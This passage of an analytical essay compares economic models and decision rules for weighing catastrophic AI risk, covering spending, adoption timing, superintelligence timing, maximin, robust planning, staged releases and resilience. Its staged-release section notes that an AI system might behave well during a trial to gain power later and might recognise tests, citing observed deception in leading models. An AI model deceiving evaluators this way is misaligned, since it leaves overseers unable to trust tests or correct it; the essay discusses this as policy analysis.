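Governments can also try to reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley argue for spending much more on this, counting only the interests of people alive today. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying that way in the next decade.

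The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million. At that value, removing that 1% risk would be worth $142,000 per person, or about $48 trillion for 340 million Americans. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth about $480 billion. Shulman and Thornley's suggestions include prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and more research on making AI follow human intentions.

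Their probabilities are open to dispute. They concede that the AI estimate is the most speculative, and that the greatest danger may be more than a decade away. They reply that the figures need not be accurate, since the risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify a programme. This is a good reply for cheap programmes, because even if the risk were ten times smaller, removing a hundredth of it would still be worth $48 billion. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how much of the risk a given programme would remove, especially for AI. The value of a statistical life also can't be treated as constant for a payment of $142,000, which is too large a share of most incomes.

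Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, makes the effect of spending an explicit assumption. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of it, and each year's worth of GDP halves whatever removable risk is left. After society has spent k years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^k

Jones values a life at $10 million, sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. (For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.) Changing one input at a time gives these results:

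| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

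These percentages look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

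If the cost is counted over all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount under the corrected formula is about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Large spending could therefore still be justified, but not if the risk is 1% and only the interests of living people count.

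### Waiting to see whether AI is dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) examines how quickly a new technology should spread while people are still learning whether it is dangerous. The paper uses "disaster" to cover more than extinction, including mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy.

In the model, each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. There is a probability μ that a disaster is on its way, and if so it has a yearly chance λ of arriving. When it arrives, the new technology does at least as much harm as good wherever it is in use, and each industry using it has a chance η of being unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology once

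extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

Acemoglu and Lensman's example sets μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%, so an industry that adopts immediately has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in the first year. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming, so by Bayes' rule μ falls to about 8% after twenty disaster-free years and about 3% after forty.

The two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. If the new one improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster, the least harmful industries should adopt it after about 18 years and the most harmful after about 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the first industries should adopt it after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster improvement lengthens the wait for harmful industries because a more capable technology also does more damage. Most of its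 benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the harm. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every industry but could not change which industries adopt first. For example, social media companies might profit from AI-made disinformation and adopt first, even if they would do the most damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-risk industries use AI freely and keeping it out of the others until it looks safer. Regulators would need a rough estimate of the possible damage in each industry, and Carpenter and colleagues question how anyone would make one in advance.

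The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a reply by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that a pause is useful only if people can learn about the harms during it. If some harms appear only in use, people would learn more from a trial in a few industries than from a general delay. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that possibility to future research.

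### Superintelligence as risky surgery

People also die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, it will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

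(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% would lower it from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is

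t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A short wait removes most of the danger when research is fast, but people often lose more years of life by waiting than they gain if research is slow.

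Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore favours building the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into the military or turn into a permanent ban, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

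Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of the paper said that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death, and that ordinary medical research might extend life without the risk. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He also said that he does not endorse an ethics that considers only existing people, but that governments mostly act for living citizens anyway. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. The critic is right, and a government that gives even some weight to humanity's continuation should wait longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

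### Why the models disagree

| Model | Whose interests count | How probability enters | Does delay reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Present and future people, with discounting | An assumed yearly risk, or the largest acceptable single risk | No |
| Jones on spending | People alive now, in the baseline | A 1% risk after ten years | No, only spending does |
| Shulman and Thornley | People alive now | A 1% risk of death per American over ten years | They focus on spending |
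| Acemoglu and Lensman | Present and future consumers, with discounting | A 20% chance of disaster that falls with each quiet year | It reveals whether a disaster is likely |
| Bostrom | People alive now | The largest acceptable risk, or a starting risk that research reduces | Yes, through safety research |

Some of these results are compatible. In his spending model, Jones takes the danger as given and asks how much to pay to reduce it, as do Shulman and Thornley. Someone could accept a 4% risk of extinction for the sake of growth and still want to spend heavily on reducing it.

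Models can calculate the largest acceptable risk without a forecast of the actual risk, but anyone using them to make a decision needs one. Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than either model allows.

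Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for delaying AI, since a fifty-year delay would matter far less to people born centuries from now than human extinction, which would cost them their entire lives. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that very long delays could be justified from their standpoint. In Jones's 91% result, counting future generations weakens the case for delay because society in that model must launch AI now or never, so refusing it denies longer lives to everyone born later.

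Acemoglu and Lensman recommend decades of caution and Bostrom often recommends months, although both assume that waiting helps. They differ mainly in what they count as lost by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman count some lost output, while Bostrom counts the deaths of about 2.5% of people each year, each of whom might have lived another 1,400 years with a successful superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a delay of 8 months. The same formula would give almost 11 years if a successful superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60.

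## Which decision rules could replace or supplement expected value?

The models in the previous section need a probability of disaster to guide a decision, and the economists who built them sometimes had to make one up. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need less information, or that give extra weight to bad possibilities when the probabilities are uncertain. These rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same system even when everyone agrees on the figures.

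### One system and two risk models

Suppose a company has two models of the risk from the example system in the first section. Under the optimistic model, the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1 in 10,000, and deploying the system has a net benefit of $35 million a year. Under the pessimistic model, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and the net benefit is minus $55 million a year. Not deploying has a net benefit of zero under both models.

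If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimistic model is right, the expected net benefit is 80% of $35 million minus 20% of $55 million, or $17 million. A company that goes by expected value would therefore deploy. It would refuse only if it thought that chance was above about 39%.

Under maximin, the company compares only the worst expected value of each option. Deploying could mean minus $55 million a year and refusing means zero, so the company refuses, and the 20% doesn't affect the decision. A stricter version compares the worst possible outcomes instead. It would reject the system because deployment could end in a $100 billion loss, even if the chance of that loss were one in a trillion.

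Under minimax regret, the company works out how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. If it deploys and the pessimistic model is right, it is $55 million a year worse off than if it had refused. If it refuses and the optimistic model is right, it misses out on $35 million. The company therefore refuses, because that choice has the smaller maximum regret.

The α-maxmin rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best results, with a weight of α on the worst:

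α × (−$55 million) + (1 − α) × $35 million

This is positive if α is below about 0.39. With only two models, the threshold is the same as for expected value, but α measures how pessimistic the company wants to be, whatever it believes about the models. The two rules can give different results when there are more models. If a third model puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and the net benefit at minus $955 million, the company can deploy under α-maxmin only if α is below about 0.035. Giving that model a 0.1% chance of being right would lower the expected value by only about $1 million.

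Farber likes α-maxmin because officials have to decide only what the best and worst plausible cases are and how much weight to give each. Politicians and the public can understand and dispute those decisions. But the choice of worst case can matter more than the choice of α, as in the third model, so an agency that uses the rule needs to defend both choices.

The company could also deploy with the $20 million safeguards from the first section, which halve the chance of disaster.

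| Option | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | $35 million | −$55 million | $17 million | $55 million |
| Deploy with safeguards | $20 million | −$25 million | $11 million | $25 million |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $35 million |

The company would still deploy without safeguards under expected value and still refuse to deploy under maximin. It would now choose the safeguards under minimax regret, and also under α-maxmin if α were between 0.33 and 0.44.

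One weakness of minimax regret is that an option the company would reject can still change its choice among the others. Suppose the company also considers a much bigger release, worth $80 million under the optimistic model and minus $200 million under the pessimistic one. The company would reject it because the regret could reach $200 million. But if the optimistic model is right, the other options now fall further short of the best one. The largest regret therefore rises to $80 million for refusing and $60 million for deploying with safeguards, while for plain deployment it stays at $55 million. The company would then drop the safeguards and choose plain deployment.

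### Caution about the odds themselves

Many people dislike not knowing the odds. Farber describes a classic experiment with two urns, one holding equal numbers of red and blue balls and the other an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they are given, even though red and blue can't both make up less than half of the second.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, turned this attitude into a decision rule. The company first calculates the expected value of deploying under each risk model. It then adjusts the results so that bad ones count for more, and averages them according to how likely it thinks each model is to be right. (Strictly, the calculation uses utility instead of money, so that it can also reflect a dislike of ordinary risk.)

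In a crude version, the company might count expected losses double. Its total would then be 80% of $35 million minus 20% of $110 million, or $6 million, so it would still deploy. If it counted losses triple, the total would be minus $5 million, so it would not deploy.

Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. Because that figure is only a best guess, the person trusts it much less than a known 20% chance in a lottery and so acts more cautiously. When this caution is extreme, the decision rule becomes maximin.

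The method separates what people believe from how cautious they are. If two officials disagree about the example system, they can find out whether one of them finds the pessimistic model more plausible or dislikes uncertainty more. Under maximin, an official might add a worse model to the list for either reason.

To use the method, though, the company needs a list of the possible models, a probability for each, and a measure of its own caution. Farber objects that nobody can supply those probabilities when the possible models are unknown. The method works much better when people disagree over two known models than when the failure is of a kind no one has described.

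### Precaution against catastrophes

The three versions of Sunstein's precautionary principle for catastrophes lead to different decisions about the example system. If the company only has to take the disaster into account, the net benefit falls from $45 million to $35 million under the optimistic model, and the company still deploys. If it has to pay for a margin of safety, it might buy the $20 million safeguards even if it believed the optimistic model, in which they prevent only $5 million of expected harm. If it has to eliminate the worst case, it refuses to deploy.

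*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) justifies precaution partly on political grounds, because officials may delay too long when a precaution costs money now and its benefits arrive much later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) separately advises regulators facing irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood to buy an "option", which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. For AI, this could mean paying for a reliable shutdown mechanism before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

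In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the same decision, because the worst case is either fairly likely or bad enough to have a large expected cost. The other two are fat tails and unknown probabilities, where Sunstein warns against giving up very large benefits.

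Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives a fuller test for when to use maximin if the probabilities are unknown. The rule makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case does not cost too much. Suppose a new technology could bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably risk the small loss for the chance of the large gain.

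The example system is a better candidate for maximin, because refusing to deploy it gives up $45 million a year and avoids a possible loss of $100 billion. But the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein builds on, also requires the worst case to be realistic. Sunstein finds this requirement puzzling, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability.

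Refusing a technology can also be catastrophic. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. If the example system might help stop a pandemic that would cost $100 billion, refusing it has as bad a worst case as deploying it. Sunstein calls such benefits "miracles". He also says that two past recommendations of maximin, Jon Elster's for nuclear power in 1983 and Gardiner's for genetically modified crops in 2006, now look badly out of date.

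Sunstein answers that people can often compare the sizes of the possible losses even when they can't estimate the probabilities. Maximin favors neither choice if their worst cases are about equally bad, but it does favor one if the other's worst case is much worse. Human extinction would rule out every later benefit of technology, whereas a country that delays a useful technology can still adopt it afterwards. This reply is strong for short delays but weaker for long ones, because people who die while waiting for a cure do not benefit when it arrives.

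### Options that hold up in many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for choices where forecasts are unreliable, such as long-term planning. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with methods that start from a single best-estimate future. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for policies that perform acceptably in most of them. They then identify what the failures have in common, redesign the policies to handle those conditions, and run the model again.

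A small version for the example system might use nine futures, pairing each of three yearly chances of disaster (1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000) with each of three disaster costs ($10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion). Suppose the company considers an option acceptable in a given future if it comes within $30 million a year of the best option. Plain deployment is then acceptable in six futures, refusing to deploy in three, and deployment with safeguards in eight.

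The safeguards fall short only in the future where the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the disaster costs $1 trillion. Analysts would then look for a way to handle that future, such as a plan to limit the damage or a warning sign that would trigger a shutdown, and test it in all nine futures.

The count of eight out of nine doesn't reflect the size of the loss in the ninth future, where the system loses $475 million a year even with the safeguards. Choosing the option with the highest count also treats the nine futures as equally likely, which Sunstein considers arbitrary when nobody knows the odds. The method is more useful for finding and repairing weaknesses in a plan than for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also can't test a plan against a disaster that the analysts didn't include in the model.

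### Fixed limits on risk

Some industries set a maximum probability for a severe failure, whatever the benefits. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to a reactor's core, and 1 in 100,000 for an accident that releases a large amount of radiation before people nearby can evacuate. The usual standard for large passenger aircraft is that each kind of system failure capable of causing a catastrophic crash should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

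Regulators based the aviation figure on the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to faults in aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them.

Neither step works well for the most capable AI models, which have no comparable accident record and no complete list of the ways they could fail. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are easier to test, but they do not limit the probability of a disaster.

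A limit also doesn't resolve a disagreement about the odds, so the company would still have to decide which model to believe. If the maximum for the example system were 1 in 10,000 a year, the system would just pass under the optimistic model but exceed the limit tenfold under the pessimistic one.

A fixed limit ignores benefits, so it would treat a system that cured a major disease the same as one that wrote advertisements. This can be an advantage when one group benefits and another bears the danger, since a developer could not use its profits to justify a large risk to strangers. But the limit has to cover the total risk as well as the risk from each system. If 1,000 AI systems each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, each would meet the limit, but the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 10%.

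Jackson and colleagues describe proposals for red lines, which treat some dangers as intolerable and prohibit the activities that create them. The proposals borrow from the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. A ban avoids measuring a probability, but someone still has to decide which AI systems are dangerous enough to prohibit.

### A small release as a way to buy information

A company can also release a system to a few customers first and use what it learns to decide whether to release it to the rest. The drawback is that everyone else goes without the system's benefits in the meantime.

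Suppose the company plans to run the example system for ten years and again thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimistic model is right. Deploying fully at once has an expected value of $17 million a year, or $170 million without discounting. If the company instead serves 5% of its customers in the first year, with 5% of the benefits and the risk, that year has an expected value of about $0.9 million. Suppose this trial also shows for certain which model is right, and the company deploys fully for the remaining nine years only if it is the optimistic one. Those years have an expected value of 80% of $35 million a year, or $252 million in total. The trial therefore raises the plan's expected value from $170 million to about $253 million.

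The trial has to be able to reveal warning signs short of a disaster, such as near misses or failed safeguards. Even ten years of full deployment without a disaster would lower the probability that the pessimistic model is right only from 20% to 19.9%, because such a run is very likely under both models. Suppose warning signs appear in 70% of trials if the pessimistic model is right and never if the optimistic one is. A clean trial would then lower the probability from 20% to 7%, and the plan would be worth about $223 million. In this example, the trial is worth its cost if it would detect a dangerous system at least 17% of the time.

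If the problem appears only at full scale, a trial has no chance of detecting it, and the plan is worth $154 million, $16 million less than immediate deployment. Waymo's experience in the San Francisco power cut shows how this can happen, because a handful of cars requesting help at once would not have overwhelmed its remote staff. A trial that finds no problem can also do harm if the company treats it as evidence that the full release is safe.

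The information from a trial is also useless if the company can't act on it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies when warning signs appear. And if an irreversible disaster can happen without warning, the trial may cause one.

Some researchers worry that an AI system could behave well during a trial in order to gain more power later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it. They also expect companies to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. A robot that breaks traffic laws because someone told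 it to fetch paperclips quickly would not be given important tasks. This screening works for systems that fail openly, but a good record on small tasks is much weaker evidence when a system can recognise a test. The value of a trial then depends on how well inspectors can detect deception.

### Preparing for failures instead of predicting them

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani argue that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central".

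Early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting would help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something far more dangerous, as would better defences against cyberattacks. A later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds examples from security: governments could pay experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and have DNA synthesis companies screen their orders more carefully. Better screening would also stop an attacker who had never used AI.

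They criticise the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It relies on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it. They add that competitors can match the leading models within months, so restrictions may delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly. That delay could still be useful if governments used it to improve defences.

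The early internet supports part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case. New kinds of computer worm caused billions of dollars of damage, and people responded with better software and faster repairs, without restricting who could use a computer. For years, defenders have also made systems safer using freely available programs that search for security flaws far faster than people can. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while. Society could learn from those attacks because it survived them, and it may not survive an engineered pandemic.

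A company that prioritises resilience also has to decide how much to spend on it. Suppose a programme of backup systems and emergency staff costs $15 million a year and would halve the damage from the $100 billion disaster. It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year under the company's optimistic model and $50 million under its pessimistic one, so it is worth the money only under the pessimistic model. If it also prevents $12 million a year of damage from storms and ordinary power cuts, it is worth the money under both. The case for resilience is therefore strongest for measures that also reduce losses from more common problems.

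Even with the programme in place, the example system would lose $5 million a year under the pessimistic model, so someone would still have to decide whether to deploy it.

Governments may also fail to build the defences in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs new laws, public money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

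Some resilience measures could make the worst outcomes more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition and more freely available models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no one company holds too much power. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can take back a model already on thousands of computers. Whether to encourage such releases therefore still depends on how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is.
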